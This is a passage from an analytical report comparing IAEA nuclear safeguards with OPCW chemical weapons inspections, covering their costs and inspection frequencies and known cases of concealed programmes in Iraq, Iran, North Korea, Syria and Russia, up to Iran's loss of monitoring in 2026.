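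Schedule 1 facilities received 5.5 per cent of industry inspections in 2024. If inspecting them took the same share of the 2026 verification budget, it would cost €1.8 million a year, or about €65,000 per facility. Schedule 1 inspections may take more or less effort than the average, but the cost is clearly small.

This budget depends on governments paying on time, and 32 states were behind with their contributions when it was adopted. In its statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the Indian delegation to the OPCW said that 241 inspections would only restore the earlier level, and that it had suggested using late payments from 2024 to fund them if money ran short.

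### What a narrower scope would save

A regime that covers only a few sites should be cheaper because inspectors can ignore everything else. The formula in paragraph 80 gives some idea of how much of the inspectors' time it would save.

Imagine a country with 30 large reactors. An enrichment plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year supplies them, and a factory turns all its product into fuel. The country also has a reprocessing plant of Rokkasho's size and another factory that makes the separated plutonium into fuel. The yearly ceilings would be:

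- 1,500 man-days for the reactors
- 660 for the enrichment plant
- 660 for the uranium fuel factory
- 2,683 for the reprocessing plant
- 2,683 for the plutonium fuel factory

The total is 8,186 man-days. Inspecting only the enrichment and reprocessing plants would take 3,343, a saving of 59 per cent. More than half of that saving would come from not inspecting the plutonium fuel factory. Inspectors would then stop tracking 8 tonnes of plutonium a year once it left the reprocessing plant, even though it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment or separation. Japan is building a plutonium fuel factory next to its reprocessing programme, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes plans to fit it with extensive unattended measuring equipment.

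If inspectors kept watching that factory, the saving would fall to 26 per cent. In a country that neither reprocessed fuel nor used plutonium, watching only the enrichment plant would save 77 per cent, because most of the original workload would come from the many reactors.

So the saving depends heavily on which sites remain on the list. Taking 30 reactors off it would save less inspection time than taking off one big reprocessing plant. These figures are legal maximums, however, and costs would fall by less than man-days, because laboratories, secure computers and trained staff are expensive even when an inspectorate has only a few plants to visit.

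### Who pays

Members of both organisations share the cost of routine inspections through their yearly contributions, so a country with a large nuclear or chemical industry does not pay separately for each visit. This removes one reason for a state to resist inspection, but it also means that countries without such an industry help pay to inspect those that have one.

Chemical weapons themselves are an exception, because states reimburse the OPCW for some verification of their weapons stocks and former production plants. The OPCW expects about €248,000 from these reimbursements in 2026, or 0.3 per cent of its budget. Such payments can support an inspectorate while there is a lot to destroy, but they shrink once the destruction is finished.

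Much of the cost never appears in either organisation's accounts. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state must run a national system that measures and records nuclear material. The state must report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of each month and the result of every stocktaking within 30 days of doing it, and the records must be kept for at least five years. Operators do much of the measuring. They must also prepare the plant for stocktaking, which at a reprocessing plant can mean stopping work for a week.

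Inspectors have to avoid hampering production, but operators can still pay a lot when equipment or design has to change. Tokai's operator spent $100 million on its plutonium fuel plant after the dispute over powder in the glove boxes. At Rokkasho, the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator shared the cost of the safeguards project.

Governments can reduce the IAEA's expenses by providing equipment. In 2019 the IAEA shared the use of 195 cameras owned by national or regional authorities, about one in eight of the cameras it relied on. It protected the cameras' data with its own cryptographic keys so that the owners could not alter the pictures undetected. As at Rokkasho, the cost of this protection offsets some of the savings from sharing.

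Settling who should pay can take a long time. Canada and the IAEA are installing new safeguards equipment at Canadian reactors and fuel stores. By mid-2025 the IAEA had finished installing cameras at one site but was still discussing costs and funding for other sites.

### Did fewer sites lead to more inspection?

The OPCW inspects a far larger share of its Schedule 1 facilities than of the plants in the looser tiers. Schedule 1 is both the shortest list and the most dangerous, so risk alone could explain the difference, and the comparison doesn't establish that shorter lists bring more frequent visits.

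In Britain, the number of sites changed more than the risk did. When only Porton Down was left to inspect, the yearly rate of inspections per organisation did not rise. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that inspectors divided a fixed national quota among the available sites.

The nuclear and chemical regimes each cover about 30 sensitive sites, but nuclear sites receive more than 40 times as many visits per site, even excluding reprocessing plants. The speed at which an enrichment plant could switch to producing weapon material can explain this gap.

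Throughput explains much of the variation in inspection among nuclear plants. If ten plants each handled 800 kg of plutonium a year, each would have a ceiling of about 849 man-days of inspection, for a total of 8,485. A single plant handling all 8,000 kg would have a ceiling of 2,683. Concentrating production therefore raises the ceiling for the remaining site to about three times that of each of the ten, while cutting the total by more than two thirds. The site's ceiling rises because it handles more plutonium, so closing nine plants without moving their work to the tenth would not raise it.

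The IAEA now considers risk more explicitly when it plans its work. Its analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material and estimate how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. The IAEA says it sets higher detection goals, and so inspects more, for short routes that involve sensitive material or the misuse of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

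The revised method had to fit within existing resources. In almost every state where the IAEA has applied it, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, while a few states needed slightly more. The IAEA can move inspectors towards the plants that matter most, but its budget limits how far it can raise the total number of visits.

Having few sites therefore makes close inspection affordable but does not guarantee it. If the OPCW used all 210 of its industry inspections in 2026 on Schedule 1 facilities, it could visit each one seven or eight times that year. Its members have chosen to use most of them on the thousands of plants where someone might make the same chemicals without declaring them.

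The table compares how often inspectors visit sites under the two regimes. Visits differ in length and purpose, so the counts don't measure how much inspectors accomplish.

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW industry inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive sites | 20 enrichment and 11 reprocessing plants (2023) | 28 Schedule 1 facilities (2024) |
| Other sites | 693 nuclear facilities, plus smaller locations (2023) | 5,044 chemical plants (2024) |
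| Legal rule on frequency | Yearly ceiling: 50 man-days for a reactor, 240 for a 1,000-tonne enrichment plant, 2,683 for a plant separating 8 tonnes of plutonium | No fixed frequency for Schedule 1 |
| Actual visits to a sensitive site | Enrichment: up to 17–21 a year (2006). Reprocessing: an inspector on every shift at Tokai | One every two and a half years (2024) |
| Average over all sites | Under 11 calendar days a year, including travel (2023) | One inspection every 25 years (2024) |
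| Total field work | Nearly 3,000 verifications (2025) | 210 inspections approved for 2026, 241 for 2027 |
| Verification budget, 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million, including work on weapons stocks and former weapons plants |
| Main source of money | Members' contributions, plus voluntary payments | Members' contributions |

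## Where did states cheat once the declared sites were watched?

Most of the serious cheating that has come to light took place outside declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that nuclear safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although each weapons programme involved ended or came to light before it produced a weapon. Less of the known cheating took place inside declared sites, and inspectors usually noticed it themselves.

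### Secret nuclear plants

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. About twice a year, inspectors checked the research reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and always found it there. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a secret enrichment programme, which grew quickly after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. The programme's largest plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, were undeclared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

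Iraq's programme stayed hidden for about a decade and came to light only after the country's defeat in the 1991 war. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. A defector and American intelligence told the inspectors what to look for. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted the programme.

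According to Baker, Iraq's near-success led policymakers to greatly strengthen safeguards. The IAEA already had the legal authority to ask whether a state's declaration was complete, but its inspectors had little information about anything a state left out and few practical ways to look for it. The agency began a reform programme in 1993, and its Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997.

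A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, exports of specialised equipment, and activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit the places involved, usually at a day's notice, and take environmental samples. They still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, but Baker notes that the protocol makes it politically much easier to follow up a tip. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea never accepted it, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

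The reform came too late to stop sales by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge designs from Urenco in the 1970s and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) cites an IAEA finding that Iran obtained about 2,000 centrifuge components and some sub-assemblies from Khan's network and other suppliers between 1985 and 2002.

An Iranian exile group revealed the unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, about 17 years after Iran's secret centrifuge work began. Iran replied, correctly, that building the plant had broken no rule, because its safeguards arrangements then required it to declare a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had also tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium there in 2003, even though Iran had renovated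 the rooms.

After Natanz came under inspection, Iran began building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been following the project for years. Iran said it had built the plant so that enrichment could continue if someone attacked Natanz.

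Iran planned a small plant at Fordow, with about 3,000 centrifuges. Voûte and Lincy estimate that Iran's standard centrifuge does about 0.8 separative work units a year, which gives the plant a capacity of about 2,400 units a year. By Goldston and colleagues' figures, a plant of that size would need about two years to make enough enriched uranium for one weapon if it started with natural uranium, but only six months if it started with uranium already enriched to 5 per cent. A secret plant is therefore much more useful to a state that can also divert low-enriched uranium from a declared one.

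Better centrifuges make secret plants easier to hide. Voûte and Lincy cite expert estimates that a later Iranian model, the IR-2m, produces 3 to 4 separative work units a year, so 600 to 800 of them could do the work of Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges. They call the use of secret sites to make weapon material "sneakout" and consider it a growing risk as Iran's designs improve.

Libya had only a research reactor and some laboratories for inspectors to watch. From 1997 it secretly bought centrifuges, parts for thousands more and a weapon design from Khan's network. American and British intelligence services learned of the purchases, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The government renounced the programme that December, apparently without having enriched any uranium.

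North Korea bought centrifuges from Khan while inspectors were in the country. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the IAEA kept inspectors there to monitor the freeze. American intelligence concluded in 2002 that North Korea was building an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied for years. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. It had expelled the inspectors by then, so they could not see the hall being built. In 2018 outside researchers used satellite images to identify a second suspected plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang.

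### What inspectors caught inside declared sites

North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, covered a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The government said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Some plutonium decays into americium over time, so a laboratory can estimate when the plutonium was last purified. The samples inspectors took pointed to at least three separate occasions. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same batch.

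Within months, inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, although they could not tell whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two places where it appeared to have put the missing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them, and North Korea refused. North Korea had cheated at a site it later declared, before the first inspector arrived.

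Inspectors arrived unannounced on 21 January 2023 at Fordow, which Iran had by then declared. The plant was running, and they found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way substantially different from the one it had declared. Iran had reported enrichment of up to 60 per cent there, but samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran said the level had fluctuated unintentionally while it was adjusting the cascades. The IAEA inspected the plant more often after that, and by May it had no further questions about the particles for the time being.

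Iran's explanation may have been true, since a few particles do not show that anyone had collected uranium enriched to that level. But inspectors found the altered pipework by arriving unannounced and the particles by wiping surfaces, so both methods worked as intended. An operator trying to make a larger quantity would have had to expect the same checks.

Inspections did less well in two other cases. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to make a weapon within months from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking at Tuwaitha. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work while the fuel was still there. The IAEA learned the full plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In 2004, soon after its Additional Protocol took effect, South Korea reported that scientists at a national research institute had secretly enriched a fraction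 of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but routine inspections had not detected the experiment.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, revealed it in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Even so, governments left the agents out of Schedule 1, and Russia never declared them. The Convention still banned Novichok weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. But the duty to declare a laboratory, and the routine inspections that follow, depend on the lists.

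Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of older chemical weapons. It finished destroying them under verification in September 2017, according to the OPCW's *Russian Federation* news page. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July 2018 after contact with the same poison. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, and OPCW laboratories confirmed their result. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death.

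In November 2019 member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the Convention took effect in 1997. The addition came into force in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia, and a German military laboratory found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok agent. The OPCW confirmed that the poison belonged to the same group as the newly listed agents, but the compound itself was not on the list.

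Doctors and laboratories, rather than inspectors at production sites, uncovered both cases, and only after someone had used the poison. An assassination takes so little poison that its makers can stay far below the Convention's production limits. Inspectors could have accounted for every tonne of Russia's declared stockpile without learning anything about Novichok.

Russia is missing from the OPCW's list of states that declared activity at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, although it declared its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites before the deadline. Its absence alone is weak evidence of cheating, since Germany and Italy are missing too. But states must declare even a small defence laboratory that makes Schedule 1 agents to test masks or detectors. Russia's official position is therefore that it has no such laboratory, and OPCW inspectors have none to visit there.

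In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of using epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, to kill Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier. *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) bases the accusation on samples that national laboratories analysed. Germany (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that the finding pointed to a second undeclared Russian programme besides Novichok. The Czech Republic (2026) said there was no plausible innocent explanation for the toxin and that Russia had still not satisfactorily explained Navalny's 2020 poisoning.

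Russia denies all of this. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's representative to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the "absurd insinuations" but said Russia was ready for a fact-based expert discussion. Russian officials quoted by the state agency TASS called both the Novichok and the frog-toxin accounts inventions. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia also argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention. This argument is weak because the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule.

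In both Novichok cases, the OPCW identified the chemical and left it to governments to name the attacker. Some accounts go further, such as a policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), which describes the organisation as having confirmed Russia's use of prohibited agents. Russia maintains that the OPCW is never allowed to name an attacker. In TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025), Tarabrin argued that any such work goes beyond the Convention.

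### Syria's incomplete list

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. Other states removed and destroyed the stockpile, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the facilities. But Syria did not declare everything, and Lennie Phillips, who led the OPCW's fact-finding mission there from 2015 to 2017, said his team's investigations had made this clear (Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

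The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) shows how little inspectors could do to resolve doubts about Syria's declaration. From 2014 they raised 26 issues with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. If all of them were, Syria had declared about a fifth of the programme's sites.

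President Bashar al-Assad's government repeatedly amended its declaration while insisting that it had nothing left to declare. Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors the access they had lacked. They returned to Syria in March 2025 and had visited nine locations by July. That month, the OPCW's Director-General told member states that the former authorities had "continuously, but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead his staff (*Opening Statement by the Director-General*, 2025).

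Samples from deteriorated barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents. Even with a cooperative government, evidence could disappear before inspectors reached it. In January 2026, inspectors went to another site, near Aleppo, to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. The Syrian authorities reported that someone had destroyed them at a scrapyard, where inspectors saw pieces that might have come from the cylinders.

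The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visiting undeclared sites discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that the bombs matched those from two attacks in 2017.

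Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that in June Syria declared these munitions, which were empty, along with another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026) reported that in early November inspectors had also identified what they believed to be production or weapons equipment.

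By May 2026 the inspectors had visited just over 20 locations in about 14 months, including a break of several weeks when they left for security reasons. At that pace, 100 visits would take nearly six years. Syria and the OPCW have since agreed to move faster. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that France told the Security Council the finds were only beginning to reveal the hidden programme.

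Syria's new government accepts that its predecessor hid weapons. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that Syrians were the victims, not the perpetrators, and that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work, according to the United Nations transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). At the same meeting, Russia's representative doubted that the finds belonged to Assad's government, pointing out that armed groups had held much of the country and that Islamic State had used chemical agents.

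Islamic State did use chemical weapons, but this does not explain the aerial bombs, which were of little use to insurgents without aircraft. Phillips recalled that Assad's chemical weapons team always maintained it had never lost control of its weapons. It had moved equipment and chemicals out of sites before the opposition captured them.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Convention lets a member with such suspicions request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and that state may not refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can use managed access to limit what they see. No member has requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's nearly 30 years.

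Governments do not publish their reasons for not requesting an inspection, so any explanation is partly inference. One likely reason is the risk that inspectors would find nothing. The accused state is allowed up to 108 hours after they arrive before it must let them into the site. With the minimum notice, that gives it five days, which may be long enough to empty a small laboratory. It could then present the lack of findings as proof of innocence.

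The accuser must also name a place to inspect. After Salisbury, Britain had strong evidence about the chemical but could make much less public about where it was produced. Naming a laboratory might have exposed an intelligence source. A request is an open accusation too, and the accused government could respond by asking to inspect a defence laboratory or drug company in the accuser's country. The first use of the procedure will seem more drastic the longer it is delayed.

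Members have had milder options, such as formal requests for clarification, which produce letters but don't give inspectors access to a building. In March 2026 the five European governments that had accused Russia over Navalny's death made such a request. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia answered with a letter about a week later. Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the same procedure in June 2025 to question Sudan about alleged chemical weapons use.

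A state that believes it has been attacked can also invite the OPCW to collect evidence on its territory, as Britain did after Salisbury. Ukraine had done so three times by July 2025, and each time the results confirmed the presence of a riot-control agent that the Convention bans in warfare. But these visits take inspectors to the victim's country, not to where the chemical was made. In Syria, a special 2013 decision already let inspectors visit any site that a member state named, so a challenge inspection would have added little.

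Without such a request, the OPCW's authority can be limited to declared sites. In June 2025 an attack damaged a facility next to a declared site in Karaj, Iran. The Director-General told member states that his staff had no mandate to inspect or monitor the facility because Iran had not declared it. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA itself can ask for access to check whether a declaration is complete. No government has to make a public accusation first, which probably helps explain why inspectors use these powers while the Convention's stronger procedure goes unused.

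### Did inspection push cheating elsewhere?

If watching a few sites pushes cheating to other sites, inspectors should already have been watching a comparable site when the hidden work began. The table shows whether they were in the main cases.

| Case | Where | Hidden for | Who exposed it | Comparable site already under inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | Mostly undeclared sites | About 10 years | Defector, American intelligence and inspectors, after a war | No, only research reactors |
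| Iran, Natanz and earlier work | Undeclared sites | About 17 years | Exile group | No |
| Iran, Fordow before 2009 | Undeclared site | At least 2 years | Western intelligence | Yes, Natanz |
| Libya, centrifuge purchases | Undeclared sites | About 6 years | American and British intelligence | No |
| North Korea, plutonium | A site it later declared | About 3 years | Inspectors | No |
| North Korea, enrichment | Undeclared sites | Several years | American intelligence | Yes, its plutonium plants |
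| Iran, Fordow in 2023 | Declared site | Unknown, probably briefly | Inspectors | Yes, Fordow itself |
| Russia, Novichok | Unknown | Decades | A chemist, then laboratories after the poisonings | No |
| Syria, undeclared weapons | Undeclared sites | More than 12 years | Inspectors, after a change of government | No, the programme came first |

Only two of the hidden programmes clearly began after inspectors were watching the state's declared sites. North Korea turned to enrichment while inspectors were monitoring its plutonium plants, and Iran began work on Fordow after Natanz had come under inspection. In the other cases, the state had started before inspectors were watching anything similar. Syria and Russia inherited secret chemical weapons programmes and left parts of them out of their declarations, rather than moving work away from declared laboratories.

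Even in those two cases, avoiding inspection was not the only possible motive. North Korea may have wanted a second route to a bomb anyway. Iran said it built Fordow because of the danger of attack, which is believable given the bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981. Avoiding inspection and avoiding attack are hard to separate as motives, because declaring a plant reveals its location to potential attackers.

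States have also hidden weapons work that was not subject to inspection. The Soviet Union kept Novichok secret long before the Convention existed. Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had no duty to declare its enrichment plant at Kahuta but still hid the project from suppliers and rivals. Governments have many reasons to keep a weapons programme secret, including avoiding sanctions and export controls. Most of the governments in the table would probably have hidden their work even if inspectors had never visited their declared sites.

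So the record gives only limited support to the idea that inspection drives cheating to other sites. It better supports the weaker claim that watching declared sites leaves secret ones as the main remaining danger. If inspection does push some states into secrecy, that is partly a success, because a state that cannot safely misuse a declared plant has to build and supply another one, and foreign intelligence services may notice.

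Nobody can count the cheating that remains undiscovered, either. Suppose states secretly built ten plants and made ten small diversions from declared ones, and outsiders found eight of the plants but only one of the diversions. Cheating at secret sites would then appear eight times as common, although both kinds were equally frequent. The actual record could be distorted in this way. No state is known to have secretly taken a weapon's worth of plutonium from a reprocessing plant under inspection, but a loss of that size could go unnoticed in a large plant's accounts.

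The missing cases also affect the durations, which come only from exposed programmes, often in countries where a government had lost a war or fallen. Programmes in more stable countries may stay hidden for longer. Even suspected cases can stay unresolved for years. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in November 2024 its Board asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, where safeguards questions had been open since 2019.

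Baker finds no known major failure of nuclear safeguards in states that also apply the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and the states that accept the protocol may be the ones with the least to hide. However, the record also omits governments that considered cheating and decided against it because they expected to be caught.

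## What happens when a state refuses or ends inspection of its key plants?

Only four of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities enrich uranium. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the agency could not give any information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock because it had lost access to those four. Inspectors had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station that same week, but Bushehr burns Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so they cannot learn anything there about the uranium Iran enriched itself.

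If one of the 4,441 chemical plants in the OPCW's lowest tier turned inspectors away, the inspectors would lose very little of their overall information about the industry. When a regime covers only a few sites, inspectors can lose nearly all of their information if a single government decides to refuse or end inspections.

### North Korea's two expulsions

North Korea produced all of its known plutonium at one complex, Yongbyon. Late in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment, the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries they had promised in return for a freeze at Yongbyon. On 21 December North Korea began breaking the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires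 three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993, when it announced its withdrawal and then suspended it.

The seals had protected about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing them by mid-2003. Outsiders could not check even part of this claim until January 2004, when North Korea showed a visiting American group the empty storage pool. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

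Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown of Yongbyon. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea expelled them again. It carried out its second nuclear test less than six weeks later, and IAEA inspectors have not worked in the country since.

The IAEA now follows Yongbyon mainly through satellite images, which are most useful for plants that give off heat. In 2021 the agency reported that the steam plant serving the reprocessing plant had run for about five months, long enough to reprocess a full load of fuel from the small reactor nearby. That July the agency saw cooling water flowing from the reactor, a sign that the reactor was running again. Analysts can use such evidence to estimate roughly how much plutonium North Korea could have made, but not how much it recovered.

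Overhead images show much less about centrifuges. In 2022 the IAEA reported that an extension had enlarged the Yongbyon enrichment building by about a third, but the images could not show how many centrifuges were inside, what type they were, or how far they enriched the uranium.

### How Iran cut back monitoring before the war

North Korea ended monitoring in ten days, but Iran reduced it in stages over several years. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra measures it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Those measures had let the IAEA follow the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which an ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover because the parts contain no nuclear material.

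For more than a year, IAEA cameras kept recording in the workshops, but Iran held the recordings and offered to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The record was also incomplete, because a sabotage attack in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of the four cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj and badly damaged another. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. About 40 others remained under its ordinary safeguards agreement. In May 2023 the agency reinstalled cameras at workshops in Isfahan that make centrifuge parts, but it still could not see the recordings. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using the right to reject individual inspectors that every state has under its safeguards agreement.

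Throughout this period, inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants. In December 2024, Iran began feeding uranium already enriched to as much as 20 per cent into Fordow, where inspectors had found the altered cascades in 2023. The IAEA calculated that the plant could then produce more than 34 kg a month of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. At that rate, it could make one significant quantity, which is about 42 kg of such uranium, in a little over five weeks. The agency asked for more frequent and intensive checks at Fordow, and Iran agreed within days.

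By mid-2025, inspectors therefore knew a lot about Iran's declared uranium but little about its centrifuges. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If enriched further, it would be enough for about ten weapons.

### From the strikes of June 2025 to the latest report

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors visit it. They planned to do so on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Together, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation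 with the agency.

Inspectors returned, but only to sites the strikes had not damaged. They went to Bushehr in late August, and on 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA reported that by mid-November Iran had allowed seven inspections at four sites in Tehran and several more at Bushehr. Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the bombed plants or provided the report on their uranium that its safeguards agreement requires. In a speech to the Board (IAEA, 2025), Director General Rafael Grossi welcomed the progress but called the checks on the enriched uranium "long overdue". The next day the Board adopted a resolution demanding regular reports on the stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

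In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of an entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The whole stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium weighs only about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride, without its containers, so a few lorries could move it. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused, citing the earlier attacks.

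The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. The IAEA recorded damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant, although some news reports have described Iran's nuclear sites as free of major strikes since 2025. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but they have resumed only at Bushehr.

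The IAEA sent its latest confidential report to governments on 13 November 2026, and several news organisations saw it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as unable to conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

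| What inspectors need to check | Last checked | What the IAEA knows now |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow and the two Natanz plants | Before 13 June 2025 | Strikes damaged all three; Iran has not reported their status |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Never | Neither its exact location nor its contents |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Before 13 June 2025 | An estimate of 440.9 kg at that date; nothing about where it is today |
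| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | No figure for centrifuges made or held |
| Bushehr power station | September 2026 | Regular inspections continue |

When the IAEA issued the November report, it had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect a loss within one month.

Iran says it still intends to meet its obligations once conditions allow. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses even to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. At the end of November, the head of Iran's nuclear programme also ruled out inspections of threatened or bombed facilities as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that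 inspectors face no technical obstacle and that Iran is stonewalling.

Iranian members of parliament have also debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would also lapse, and the IAEA would lose the legal basis for all its requests for access.

### Why new visits cannot restore the centrifuge record

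Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since they last measured it. If the seal on a cylinder is intact and a camera has recorded the room, they don't need to measure the uranium again. If the record is broken, they have to work out the inventory again from whatever they can find.

Restarting verification of Iran's uranium would be difficult but possible in principle, because inspectors know roughly how much there should be. They could weigh and sample the cylinders Iran showed them and compare the total with the estimate for 13 June 2025. If Iran presented almost 441 kg, most of the worry would be over. If it presented less and said the rest was under the rubble, inspectors might have to excavate a collapsed hall to test that explanation. A shortfall of one tenth would be 44 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity.

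Centrifuges are harder because no comparable starting figure exists. The number of hidden machines is

hidden = made − installed − stored − scrapped

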